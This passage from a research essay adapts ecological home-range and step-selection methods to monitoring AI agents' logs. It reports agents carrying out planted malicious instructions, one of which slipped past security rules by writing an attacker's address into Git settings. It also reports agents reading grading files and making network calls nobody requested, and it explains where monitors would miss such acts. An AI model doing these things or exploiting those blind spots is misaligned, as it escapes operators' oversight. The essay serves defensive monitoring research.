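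Wang and colleagues found that most methods of logging agents work from inside the agent's software, and only a few combine this with observation from outside. Outside records also have gaps. They usually don't show which step of the task led to a connection, and AgentSpy's summary of a run lists the files an agent wrote but not their contents. In a separate test of AgentSpy's security rules, an agent carried out hidden malicious instructions in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14. In the other four, the agent added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a version-control program, inside its own working folder. A range measured in files would probably miss this too, because the agent stayed inside that folder.

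### Comparing runs without distances

Bühler and colleagues summarize each run as a star graph. The center stands for the whole run, and each line from it leads to one command, file or host, with a count of how often the agent used it. They chose this over a tree of processes because process numbers change from run to run, while file names stay the same.

To compare two runs, they turn the counts for each type of resource into proportions, which gives every run a utilization distribution over its hosts, another over its files and a third over its commands. The similarity of runs $a$ and $b$ for one type is

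$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_r \min\big(p_a(r),\,p_b(r)\big)}{\sum_r \max\big(p_a(r),\,p_b(r)\big)},$$

where $p_a(r)$ is the share of run $a$'s use that went to resource $r$. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the runs have nothing in common. The overall similarity is the average over the three types.

The reference-checking agent did its task three times, with these contacts:

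| Host | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 | 165 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Bing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| DBLP | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DuckDuckGo | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Runs 1 and 2 each have 175 contacts. Adding up the smaller of the two runs' shares for each host gives 155/175, and adding up the larger gives 195/175, so the similarity, which is the ratio of these sums, is 0.79. Run 3 reached three hosts that neither earlier run had used, but its similarity to run 2 is only slightly lower, at 0.76, because those hosts received only 21 of its 261 contacts. The 95% range, counted in contacts, grows from three hosts to four, adding Bing but leaving out DBLP and DuckDuckGo, while the full list of hosts doubles from three to six. Run 3 differs much more in its commands, with a similarity of only 0.36 to each of the other runs.

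The main experiment used 77 tasks, and the agent attempted each task three times with each of three models. There is no independent measure of how alike two runs are, so Bühler and colleagues assumed that runs of the same task should be more alike than runs of different tasks. They compared sets of three runs of one task with mixed sets, in which one or two runs came from the task whose guidance documents differed most from those of the first. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for unmixed sets and 0.30 for mixed ones. Over all three models, the runs in the unmixed set were more alike in 92.2% of comparisons.

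Star graphs can therefore distinguish very different jobs, but this was a fairly easy test because the other task was always the least similar one available. It doesn't show that the measure would detect an agent doing its usual job plus one odd thing, and the host counts above suggest that it might not. Repeats of the same task averaged 0.60, so an alarm would also have to allow for a lot of ordinary variation. Hosts alone would often not help, since the agent contacted a host other than the model's provider in only 31 of the 77 tasks.

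Bühler and colleagues relied on two human readers to find odd behavior. They read AgentSpy's reports for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests, and flagged 16 combinations (18%) for activity unrelated to the task in at least one run. The agent used the network in ways nobody had requested in eight combinations, read the files used to grade it in six, and explored its surroundings in five. Some combinations included more than one of these behaviors.

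The 18% is a share of combinations, and the share of individual runs could be as low as 6%. The share of combinations also varied by model, from 2 of 40 with gpt-5.6-terra to 11 of 27 with deepseek-v4-flash. "Unrelated" is a broad label that includes the DuckDuckGo search in run 3, which the agent made to check the references it had been given.

### 28 million tool calls

The largest public collection of such logs comes from GitHub, a site where developers store and share each project's code in a repository. GitHub runs coding agents on its own machines, and anyone can read their logs if the repository is public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories. The sessions date from May 2025 to September 2026, include ones that failed, and contain 28,487,431 tool calls.

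| Type of tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| File operations, such as viewing, editing and searching | 39.9% |
| Shell commands | 37.4% |
| Setup and progress | 14.2% |
| GitHub operations, such as commenting | 3.8% |
| Code review and scanning | 2.1% |
| Other, including helper agents, memory and browsing | 2.6% |

If we measure range by type of tool, the 95% range is the first four rows, which make up 95.3% of calls. But the shell can start almost any program. An agent could switch from running tests to copying files to an outside server without changing its range or the proportions within it, because both count as shell commands.

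The dataset includes the text of each command, so an analyst could use finer categories, though the text still doesn't show what a script did. Individual records are also short, averaging about 16 sessions and 700 tool calls per repository. The dataset doesn't record the model for a quarter of sessions, so an analyst often couldn't check whether a new range came with a new model.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the opposite problem: its coverage is broad, but it doesn't track individual agents. It randomly samples 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which customers' software uses to reach its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to link the calls into sessions, so it analyzed each one separately. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

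These figures describe something like the range of a species. Without links between calls, nobody can estimate one agent's range or measure autocorrelation, and a thousand calls from one agent look the same as one call from each of a thousand agents. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives too much weight to deployments that make many calls. The distribution could therefore shift when one busy customer grows, even if no agent changes its behavior. Anthropic also leaves out groups of actions that involve too few calls or customers, so the rarest activities are missing. It can link whole sessions in its own product Claude Code, but people mostly use that for programming.

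### Giving names a distance

With an embedding, an analyst can turn each file path, command or host into a point and apply the spatial estimators from earlier sections. But the distances are arbitrary. Two files may be close because their names are similar, they share a folder, one depends on the other, or both hold passwords. Each definition of closeness gives a different map, and the analyst can't tell from the log which one is right.

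Similar wording can hide a difference in risk, as with reading and deleting a file. If the name of an attacker's site is a misspelling of a well-known download site's name, a kernel could place the agent's first visit there within its usual range. Reading a harmless manual on an unfamiliar subject might look like a long excursion.

Embeddings are more helpful when an agent writes the command for the same test run in dozens of ways, because exact matching would count each version as a new place.

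An analyst can also use an embedding to decide which items count as the same, and then count the groups. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, did this with failures in 4,961 sessions of coding agents. They had an AI model describe the main failure in each failed session, turned the descriptions into embeddings, and grouped those above a chosen level of similarity. This gave 538 kinds of failure, compared with 451 when an AI model did the final grouping instead. With embeddings used this way, the choice of distance affects only which descriptions are grouped together.

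### Hosts as species

Ecologists who sample insects in a forest know that they have missed some species, and they estimate how many from the species they have seen only once. The standard method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, estimates the probability that the next record belongs to a new category as

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $f_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. Suppose an agent's log has 1,000 host contacts and 12 of them went to hosts that appear only once. The chance that the next contact reaches a new host is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

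Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. Each contact can be removed from the log and checked against the rest. If its host doesn't appear there, the contact would have been a discovery. Doing this for all 1,000 contacts gives 12 discoveries, so a new contact should be a discovery about 1.2% of the time.

By this estimate, the other 98.8% of future contacts will go to hosts already in the log. This figure is comparable to the share of an animal's later locations that fall inside its estimated range, but the analyst can calculate it without a distance or a bandwidth.

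The estimate is less certain than it looks, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good-Turing to facts that appear only once in training data, cites a guarantee for independent records. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 contacts and 95% confidence, the error bound is 16 percentage points. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller. But to guarantee an error below one point, an operator would need about 257,000 independent contacts.

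A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen categories as roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of categories that appear exactly twice. If six hosts appear twice in the same log, the estimate is about 12 unseen hosts. This is the closest equivalent to estimating the size of a range, except that a host the agent might contact once a year counts as much as one it uses every hour.

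Both estimates depend on how finely the analyst divides the categories. If an agent gives each temporary file a random name, every such file appears once and the estimated chance of seeing something new is far too high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with text, because paraphrases that its grouping method fails to merge raise the number of items seen once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divided 14 human activities, recorded by wearable sensors, into 44 and then 78 narrower states. The estimated share of activity in states with too little data rose, even though the recordings were the same.

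### Bursts

Good-Turing assumes independent records, but an agent's contacts come in bursts. Suppose that after each contact an agent has a 5% chance of moving to another site, which it picks at random from millions. In 1,000 contacts it will use about 50 sites, with an average of 20 contacts at each. Only two or three sites will appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next contact is at a new site is about 0.25%. The true chance is about 5%, because nearly every move takes the agent to a new site.

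Pananjady and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that the error doesn't go away as the log gets longer. They correct it by removing a window of records around each contact, rather than just the contact, and checking whether its host appears in the rest of the log. If the window is much longer than a typical burst, nearly every contact in the example would count as a discovery, which correctly reflects how little of the agent's long-run range the log has covered. The drawback is a smaller effective sample, as with autocorrelated animal tracks.

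The plain estimate fails badly for the reference-checking agent. The agent's code made about five connections for each title it looked up, so a single lookup could never leave a host with just one contact. No host appears only once in the 350 contacts of runs 1 and 2, so the estimate is zero, but 8% of contacts in run 3 went to new hosts.

Removing windows wouldn't have helped here, because all three hosts in run 1 also appear in run 2. Two runs were too few. With run 3 included and runs as the unit, three hosts each appear in only one run, so the next run should reach one new host on average. It may still be unlikely to reach any, because new hosts can appear together, as they did in run 3. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026), a study of software testing, points out that the expected number of new items is only an upper limit on the chance of finding any.

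### From software testing to AI

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these estimators to a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. He treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path.

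The fuzzer had found 4,944 paths by then, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was probably almost a fifth too high, though it correctly indicated that many paths remained.

Fuzzers like this one also adapt, building new inputs from those that reached new parts of the program. Ten minutes into the same test, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it had run 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such cases, so a tester who trusts them may stop far too early. Agents adapt in much the same way, because a search result or a page of links gives them new places to go. He and colleagues found that file paths in recent results helped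 predict an agent's next move. Good-Turing estimates will therefore probably be too low for agents as well.

Researchers have since applied the idea to AI models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) draws on earlier work about the size of Shakespeare's vocabulary to study how many theorems language models know. Li and colleagues come closest to agent logs, although they count kinds of failure rather than files or hosts. They found 538 kinds in only 738 failed sessions, so at least 338 kinds occurred just once.

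They wanted to know when a developer can stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary confidence limit after every session gets many chances to stop on a lucky result, so they built an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it by drawing sessions at random from their collection, so they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure. That chance started near 15%, and their limit took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. In 97.3% of trials, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout the first 3,000 sessions. It was much tighter than the Good-Turing limit, which at 3,000 sessions adds about nine percentage points to the estimate regardless of the data.

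The guarantee requires independent sessions from a fixed mix of tasks and an agent that doesn't change. Under those conditions, the chance of something new can only fall as testing continues. For a deployed agent, that chance can rise, for example when the operator adds a tool or assigns a different kind of job, and the limit would no longer hold. Li and colleagues also warn that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. Counting hosts also ignores harm, since a new documentation site and an attacker's server each count as one.

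## Shopping agents: step-selection analysis

An operator can enlarge an agent's range by giving it a new tool, without changing the agent itself, just as removing a fence can enlarge an animal's range. The range estimators described so far can't distinguish a range that grew this way from one that grew because the individual's preferences changed, since they don't account for what else the individual could have done.

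Ecologists distinguish between use, availability and selection, as Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2024) explain in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*. Use is where the animal was, availability is where it could have gone, and selection is use relative to availability. A deer that spends half its time in forest selects forest if forest covers a tenth of the ground within reach, and avoids it if forest covers nine tenths.

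Step-selection analysis compares each observed step with other steps the animal could have taken from the same place. *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (2026) calls it the most common framework for animal movement. An older method, resource selection, treats an animal's whole home range as available, even though a deer can't cross its range in an hour. Analysts often outline that range with a minimum convex polygon. The two methods can give different results. When Florko and colleagues tracked a ringed seal, its selection for areas with diverse prey looked stronger under resource selection than under step selection, but neither result was statistically significant once they allowed for autocorrelation.

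### Steps taken and steps available

The model has two parts. The movement kernel $\phi$ describes where the animal would go next if all ground were equally attractive, and the selection function $w$ describes how attractive each place is. The probability density of a step to $x_{t+1}$, given the locations $x_{1:t}$ so far, is their product divided by its total over everywhere the animal could have gone:

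$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\phi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,w(x_{t+1})}{\int \phi(z\mid x_{1:t})\,w(z)\,dz}.$$

Suppose a deer can reach only two patches, and by movement alone it would go to the near one 80% of the time and the far one 20%. The near patch is grass, with a weight of 1, and the far patch is forest, with a weight of 6. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.8 for the grass and 1.2 for the forest, so the deer goes to the forest 1.2/2.0, or 60%, of the time.

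A real landscape has infinitely many places to go, and the integral usually has no exact formula. As Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, analysts approximate it with a sample of alternative locations, called control points. In the simplest version, they draw these from a movement kernel fitted to the observed steps. They then write the selection function as $w=e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is a habitat measurement such as forest cover, and choose the coefficient $\beta$ that makes the observed choices most likely:

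$$L(\beta)=\prod_t\frac{e^{\beta h_{t,0}}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}e^{\beta h_{t,i}}}.$$

Here $h_{t,0}$ is the habitat at the place the animal went at step $t$, and the other $h_{t,i}$ are the habitats at its $m$ control points. This is conditional logistic regression. Suppose there are 100 steps, each step offers one forest location and three grass locations, and the animal went to the forest in 60 of them. The best-fitting weight $\beta$ satisfies $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)=0.6$, so $e^\beta=4.5$, which means the animal chose forest 4.5 times as often as any one grass location.

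Studies have used anywhere from 2 to 200 control points per step. Michelot and colleagues recommend adding more until the estimates stop changing.

### Movement that already reflects preference

Fitting the movement kernel before estimating selection introduces a bias. An animal that likes forest tends to linger there, so its observed steps are shorter than they would be on uniform ground. Control points drawn from those steps lie too close to the animal, and many fall in the same forest. The analysis then overestimates how available forest was and underestimates the animal's selection for it.

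Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, estimate movement and selection together. The analyst still draws control points from a rough distribution of step lengths, but also puts each step's length $l$ and its logarithm into the regression. If the rough distribution is a gamma distribution with shape $b_1$ and scale $b_2$, its density is proportional to $l^{\,b_1-1}e^{-l/b_2}$. Multiplying by the fitted terms gives

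$$l^{\,b_1-1}e^{-l/b_2}\times e^{\beta_l l+\beta_{\ln}\ln l}=l^{\,b_1+\beta_{\ln}-1}\,e^{-l\,(1/b_2-\beta_l)},$$

which is a gamma distribution again, with a corrected shape and scale. Suppose the observed steps have a shape of 2 and a scale of 100 meters, so they average 200 meters. If the regression gives $\beta_l=0.002$ and $\beta_{\ln}=0$, the corrected scale is 125 meters, and the animal would have averaged 250 meters on uniform ground.

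Avgar and colleagues tested this on simulated animals whose true movement rules they knew. The integrated models explained the tracks better than the older models did, and they estimated natural steps to be longer than the observed ones. These estimates were still slightly too short, because an animal doesn't travel in a straight line between records. The correction to the selection estimates was fairly small, and it was smaller still in landscapes with large patches of similar habitat.

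### Eight products on a page

No published study appears to have fitted a step-selection model to the logs of deployed agents. The closest work comes from shopping experiments, which record both what the agent chose and all the options it could have chosen.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store called ACES. An agent sees a screenshot of eight similar products in two rows of four, and picks one to buy for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. On each page they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

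They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analyzed each with a conditional logit, which is the same model as conditional logistic regression. If $U_{ij}$ is the sum of the effects of product $j$'s attributes on page $i$, the probability that the agent picks it is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_{ik}}}.$$

This has no movement kernel, because each page is a single choice with no step before it. It also needs no control points, because the denominator covers all eight options exactly. Each product also had its own constant, to absorb whatever made it generally attractive. The fitted coefficients imply these multipliers on a product's weight:

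| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Twice as many reviews | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Price 10% higher | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

If Gemini picked a product 10% of the time, adding an "Overall Pick" tag would raise that to 43%. GPT-4.1 strongly favored products in the first column, Claude those in the middle two, and Gemini those in the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

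### Two products in two tabs

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave many more models a simpler choice. Their software, ABxLab, changes web pages before an agent sees them. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The main experiment combined 50 pairs of products with ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and put each message on the first product, the second or neither. Across all versions, 17 models made more than 80,000 choices.

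Cherep and colleagues mainly used a linear probability model, which treats the chance of choosing a product as a sum of separate effects and gives results in percentage points. In 14 of the 17 AI models, a higher rating raised the chance of selection by 34 to 81 points. Being cheaper had a significant effect of 15 to 34 points in 13 models. Thirty people who made the same kinds of choices showed effects of 5 points for ratings and 9 for price, neither statistically significant.

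The price effect was often much larger when both products had the same rating. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rose from 30 points to 93. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of rules, in which the agent uses price when ratings are tied. But fixed weights on price and rating would produce much the same result. An effect of 93 points means choosing the cheaper product about 97% of the time, or odds of about 28 to 1. If a higher rating multiplies the odds of choosing a product by 65, and the cheaper product has the higher rating in half the pairs, fixed weights would give a price effect of 30 points and a rating effect of 70, close to the measured 30 and 65. So a change in the available options can triple an effect measured in percentage points without any change in the agent's preferences.

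Percentages also hide differences between preferences that are already strong. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found six sales messages that each won at least 95% of choices between equally priced products. They then raised the price of the promoted product until agents chose it only half the time, which took an increase of 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the message. Similarly, if an agent already uses a tool almost every time it can, its preference for that tool may grow much stronger without any visible change in its log.

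### What random assignment adds

In a real store, products may be in the top row because they sell well. A regression on the store's logs would then overestimate the effect of the row by including some of the products' own appeal. Controlling for price and rating helps, but it can't correct for differences that weren't recorded. ACES randomly assigned products to the top row, so on average they were no better than the others. Any consistent advantage of the top row must therefore come from the position itself.

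ABxLab's main experiment used the products' real ratings and prices, so cheaper products might have differed in other ways too. Cherep and colleagues checked this by editing the pages to make the prices equal. The agents' preference for the originally cheaper products then largely disappeared, which is good evidence that they were responding to price.

An agent's log has the same weakness as the store's. Operators tend to provide file-editing tools when the job involves changing files, so the log may show strong selection for those tools even if the agent has no preference for them. To measure the preference, an operator could run the same test tasks many times with randomly chosen sets of tools.

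### Nine read tools and one write tool

Suppose an agent can use nine tools that read data and one that changes it, and it uses the write tool for 30% of its calls. Give each read tool a weight of 1 and the write tool a weight of $w$. Then

$$\frac{w}{w+9}=0.30,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\approx3.86.$$

The operator now replaces four of the read tools with write tools, leaving five of each. If the weights stay the same, the share of calls that go to write tools becomes

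$$\frac{5\times3.86}{5\times3.86+5}\approx0.79.$$

Use of write tools has risen from 30% to 79%, but selection has not changed. A range measured by use would correctly show growth, and the operator may have good reason to worry about an agent that changes things so often. But the new set of tools caused the increase, so investigating the model would be a mistake. If the share had stayed at 30%, the weight would have dropped to 0.43, and a range based on use would not have shown the ninefold fall in selection.

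This calculation assumes that each new tool draws calls from all the others in proportion to their weights. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) notes that it can be restrictive. If the five write tools are just five ways to edit a file, the agent may first decide whether to edit and then pick a tool. Its share of write calls would then stay at 30% however many editing tools it had, and a rise to 79% would mean it had become much more inclined to edit. We can't distinguish these two kinds of agent using a log from before and after the change, but we could with an experiment that varies the number of write tools on the same tasks.

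### 177,000 published tools

Downloads of tools for AI agents in general have shifted toward tools that change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. An AI model sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyze it), and action tools (which modify something outside the agent). Over 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies.

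The study doesn't record which tools agents called, so it doesn't show that agents now use action tools more than reading tools. Tools come in packages called servers, and Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. An agent could install a server with ten action tools and one reading tool, and only ever call the reading tool. The download figures are therefore closer to a measure of which tools are available than of which are used.

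An agent's use of action tools can grow a lot with no change in selection. If its tools matched the download shares, its use of action tools would rise from 27% to 65% with no preference, and from 59% to 88% with the weight of 3.86 from the example.

The data do show some selection by developers and their automated installations, whose choices determine which tools are available to the agents. Action tools were 36% of those published but received about 65% of downloads, so on average each was downloaded roughly three times as often as a tool of another kind. That figure is rough because Stein could match downloads to only about a fifth of the servers.

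### What was on offer

An analyst who gets availability wrong will also get selection wrong. Suppose a company's catalog has nine read tools for every write tool, but the agent sees five of each and uses write tools 79% of the time. An analyst who treats the catalog as the available set would estimate a selection weight for write tools of about 35 instead of 3.86.

This is a realistic mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when a library has hundreds of tools, the software often shows the model only the few most relevant to the request. The available set can therefore change at every step, so the log has to record it each time.

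An agent can also choose not to call any tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 100 requests to review something. The model called its only tool 4% of the time when that tool wrote files, and every time when it submitted reviews. An analyst who looked only at the calls would miss this difference, because each tool received all the calls in its own test.

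With these precautions, availability is easier to define for an agent than for an animal, because software can save the exact list of tools it showed the agent, while nobody can list the places a deer considered. The log may still contain attempts at actions the software didn't offer, such as the coding agent's attempt to read the login settings. The step-selection model gives these actions a probability of zero, so the analyst has to set those rows aside and read them individually.

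Free-text arguments are much harder to handle. A shell tool is one item on the list, but it accepts any command. Stein also found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. When choosing an argument, an agent has effectively unlimited options, as a deer does when it moves, so the analyst needs control points.

The obvious source of control commands is the agent's own earlier commands, but those already reflect its preferences. If the controls have the same mix of reading and deleting as the observed commands, the estimated selection for deleting will be close to zero, however much the agent favors it. Avgar and colleagues corrected a milder form of this bias in step lengths. It might be better to list the existing files and pair each with every operation the agent's permissions allow, though this would still leave out new files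 and most of the internet.

### Habits, list order and sales language

An agent's habits in choosing tools play a role similar to step length in animal movement. *AutoTool* (2025) found that for most tools, only a few others are likely to come next, a pattern it calls "tool usage inertia". Suppose an agent nearly always runs the tests after editing a file. If a new job requires more editing, the agent will also run the tests more often, which could look like a stronger preference for testing in a model without a term for the previous tool. Including that term in the regression, as Avgar and colleagues do with step length, should remove much of this error.

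The order in which tools are listed can affect which one an agent chooses, and it is easy to overlook. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between tools with identical descriptions. The first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, or roughly 86% to 14%, so the models chose it about six times as often. With the same sixfold weight on the first position in a list of ten, an agent with no preference for writing would choose a write tool 40% of the time if it were listed first. That is more than the 30% in the example, from which the operator might have concluded that the agent preferred writing.

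The wording of a tool's description also affects how often agents choose it. Adding praise with no factual content, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share by about 43 points. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five interchangeable services and found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request. A provider could therefore increase an agent's use of its tool by rewriting one sentence, with no change to the agent or its list of tools. An analyst would need saved copies of the descriptions to identify the cause.

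### Whose preferences

Pooling logs from different agents can hide strong preferences. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, DeepSeek-V3 chose the first of two neutral listings 60 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second by 59 points. An analyst who combined equal numbers of their choices would find almost no effect of order. Ecologists have the same problem with animals, and recent step-selection models give each animal its own coefficients. For agents, the analyst would need at least a separate set of coefficients for each model.

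Instructions also change preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices and other attributes mattered much less. This is another reason to treat the deployment as the individual and refit the model whenever its instructions change.

Even a routine update can alter selection. Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products had not changed, so in this case the shift in use came from the agent.

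## Roe deer that moved their range: how to flag expansion

Some roe deer in the Italian Alps have separate summer and winter ranges, and others stay in one place all year. Gurarie, Cagnacci and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for modelling range shifts and migrations*, tracked a population there with GPS collars from 2005 to 2008. Many of the deer skipped their migration in the mild winter of 2006–07, although some of the same animals moved a long way in harsher winters. Those that did migrate nearly always went back to the same places, even after skipping a season. A deer's range could therefore change a lot between years because of the weather, without any change in the deer itself. Similarly, an alarm can show an AI agent's operator that the agent's range changed without showing why.

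Gurarie and colleagues model an animal's position at time $t$ as the center of its range plus its movement around that center:

$$\mathbf z(t)=\mathbf m(t)+\mathbf r(t).$$

The center $\mathbf m(t)$ stays at one point until the move begins, travels in a straight line to a second point, and stays there. The movement $\mathbf r(t)$ is either independent noise or one of the autocorrelated processes from the kernel method, and 95% of it falls within a circle of area $A$. Fitting the model estimates the two centers, the start and duration of the move, the area, and the correlation time, all with confidence intervals.

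*Migration and range change estimation*, a software guide, analyzes the track of one deer, Michela. She left her winter range around the start of May 2005, moved 5.4 kilometers in about a week, and returned in mid-November. The range shift index is the distance between two range centers divided by the diameter of the 95% area. It was 6.0 for Michela's spring move and 0.2 between her first and second winter ranges.

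The software also tests whether a shift happened, whether the animal stopped over on the way, and whether it returned to its original range. Each test compares how well two models fit the track. Michela spent about 16 days just over half a kilometer north of her eventual summer range, and a model with this stopover fitted much better than one without it.

The p-values from these tests should be read with some caution. In the guide's return test, the model with three free ranges fits worse than the one that forces the third range to match the first. The first model includes the second as a special case, so it would fit at least as well if the software had found the best version of both. The conclusion is still probably right, since the two winter centers were only 200 meters apart.

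The shift test can raise too many false alarms because the software searches for the most likely date of a move before testing whether there was one. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, measured the effect of a similar search. Several tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5% when the date was fixed in advance, but 30% to 51% when Song applied the same thresholds to the most suspicious date in each series.

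For agents, the bigger limitation is that the basic model uses a single area for all of an animal's ranges. It can't represent a range that grows without moving unless the analyst gives each period its own area.

### Four changes that look alike

An action outside an agent's old range could be a brief excursion, or it could mean that the range has moved or grown, or that the agent never had a stable range. Ecologists distinguish excursions from moves by how long the animal stays away. *Variation in movement patterns of mule deer* splits a track wherever the average squared distance from the starting point changes, but counts a new range only if the deer stays for a minimum number of consecutive days. An operator could apply a similar rule to an agent's log, but would have to review short excursions separately.

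Some animals have no stable range to use as a baseline. *Spatial overlap of gray wolves and ungulate prey changes seasonally* classes wolves with four or more ranges as nomadic and puts wolves whose strategy is unknown in a separate category. *Social and environmental transmission spread different sets of gut microbes* estimates ranges for only 104 of 157 wild mice, because the variograms of the others did not show a complete and stable record. An operator should expect to leave some agents out of a range alarm for the same reason.

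Telling a larger range from a moved one takes two measures. One is the share of new actions outside the old 95% area. If the distribution is a round Gaussian and its area grows by a factor $k$ around the same center, that share is $0.05^{1/k}$. The other is the overlap between the old distribution $p$ and the new one $q$, which ecologists usually measure with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$B=\int\sqrt{p(r)\,q(r)}\,dr.$$

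As *Bison and bighorns* explains, this is 0 if the distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. *Love thy neighbour* uses it to compare the ranges of the same buffalo in different seasons. For round Gaussians, the two measures give:

| Change | New actions outside the old 95% area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.00 |
| Area doubles in place | 22% | 0.94 |
| Area quadruples in place | 47% | 0.80 |
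| Center moves by 0.29 diameters | 22% | 0.78 |
| Center moves by one diameter | 99.5% | 0.05 |

A doubled range and a slightly moved one put the same share of actions outside the original range, but the move reduces the overlap much more. Overlap alone would be a poor way to flag expansion, because even a doubling barely lowers it. The share outside is more sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. By the same arithmetic, about 14% of Michela's second-winter locations would have fallen outside her first-winter range, even though the two ranges count as the same place under the return test.

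Overlap can also be computed for named resources by replacing the integral with a sum. Like the similarity measure for star graphs, it barely drops when an agent contacts a few new hosts. For example, it is 0.95 between runs 2 and 3 of the reference-checking agent.

Estimated overlap tends to fall below 1 by chance, especially with few independent records. The goose study *Do GPS collars and coded neckbands tell the same story* kept estimates with an effective sample size as low as 1, which may be acceptable for an average over many pairs of birds but not for an alarm about one agent. It is safer to compute the overlap between many pairs of earlier months and flag a new value only if it falls below their usual range.

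### An alarm from the 95% area

The simplest way to flag expansion is to count how many new actions fall outside the 95% area from an earlier period. If the range hasn't changed, about 10 out of 200 independent actions should fall outside it, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}\approx3.1$. A count of 19 would be nearly three standard deviations too high, and a count at least that high would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

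An agent's actions are rarely independent, though. If the 200 actions carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, then 19 outside the range is equivalent to 1.9 out of 20. We would expect 1, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the count is within one standard deviation of normal.

Song's simulations show that ignoring the correlation between successive values can cause many false alarms. Song generated 1,000 series with no change, in which each value had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. A test that shuffled the values as if they were independent found a change in 488 of the series, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Shuffling blocks of 20 consecutive values lowered the rate to 4.5%, but that test detected only 22% of real changes. With blocks of five, the test detected 70% of real changes and had a false-alarm rate of 10.4%.

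The coverage alarm involves the same trade-off. With 20 independent actions, an operator could sound the alarm when four or more fall outside the area, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. In the Gaussian example, this threshold would catch a doubling of the range 68% of the time and a 50% increase only 28% of the time.

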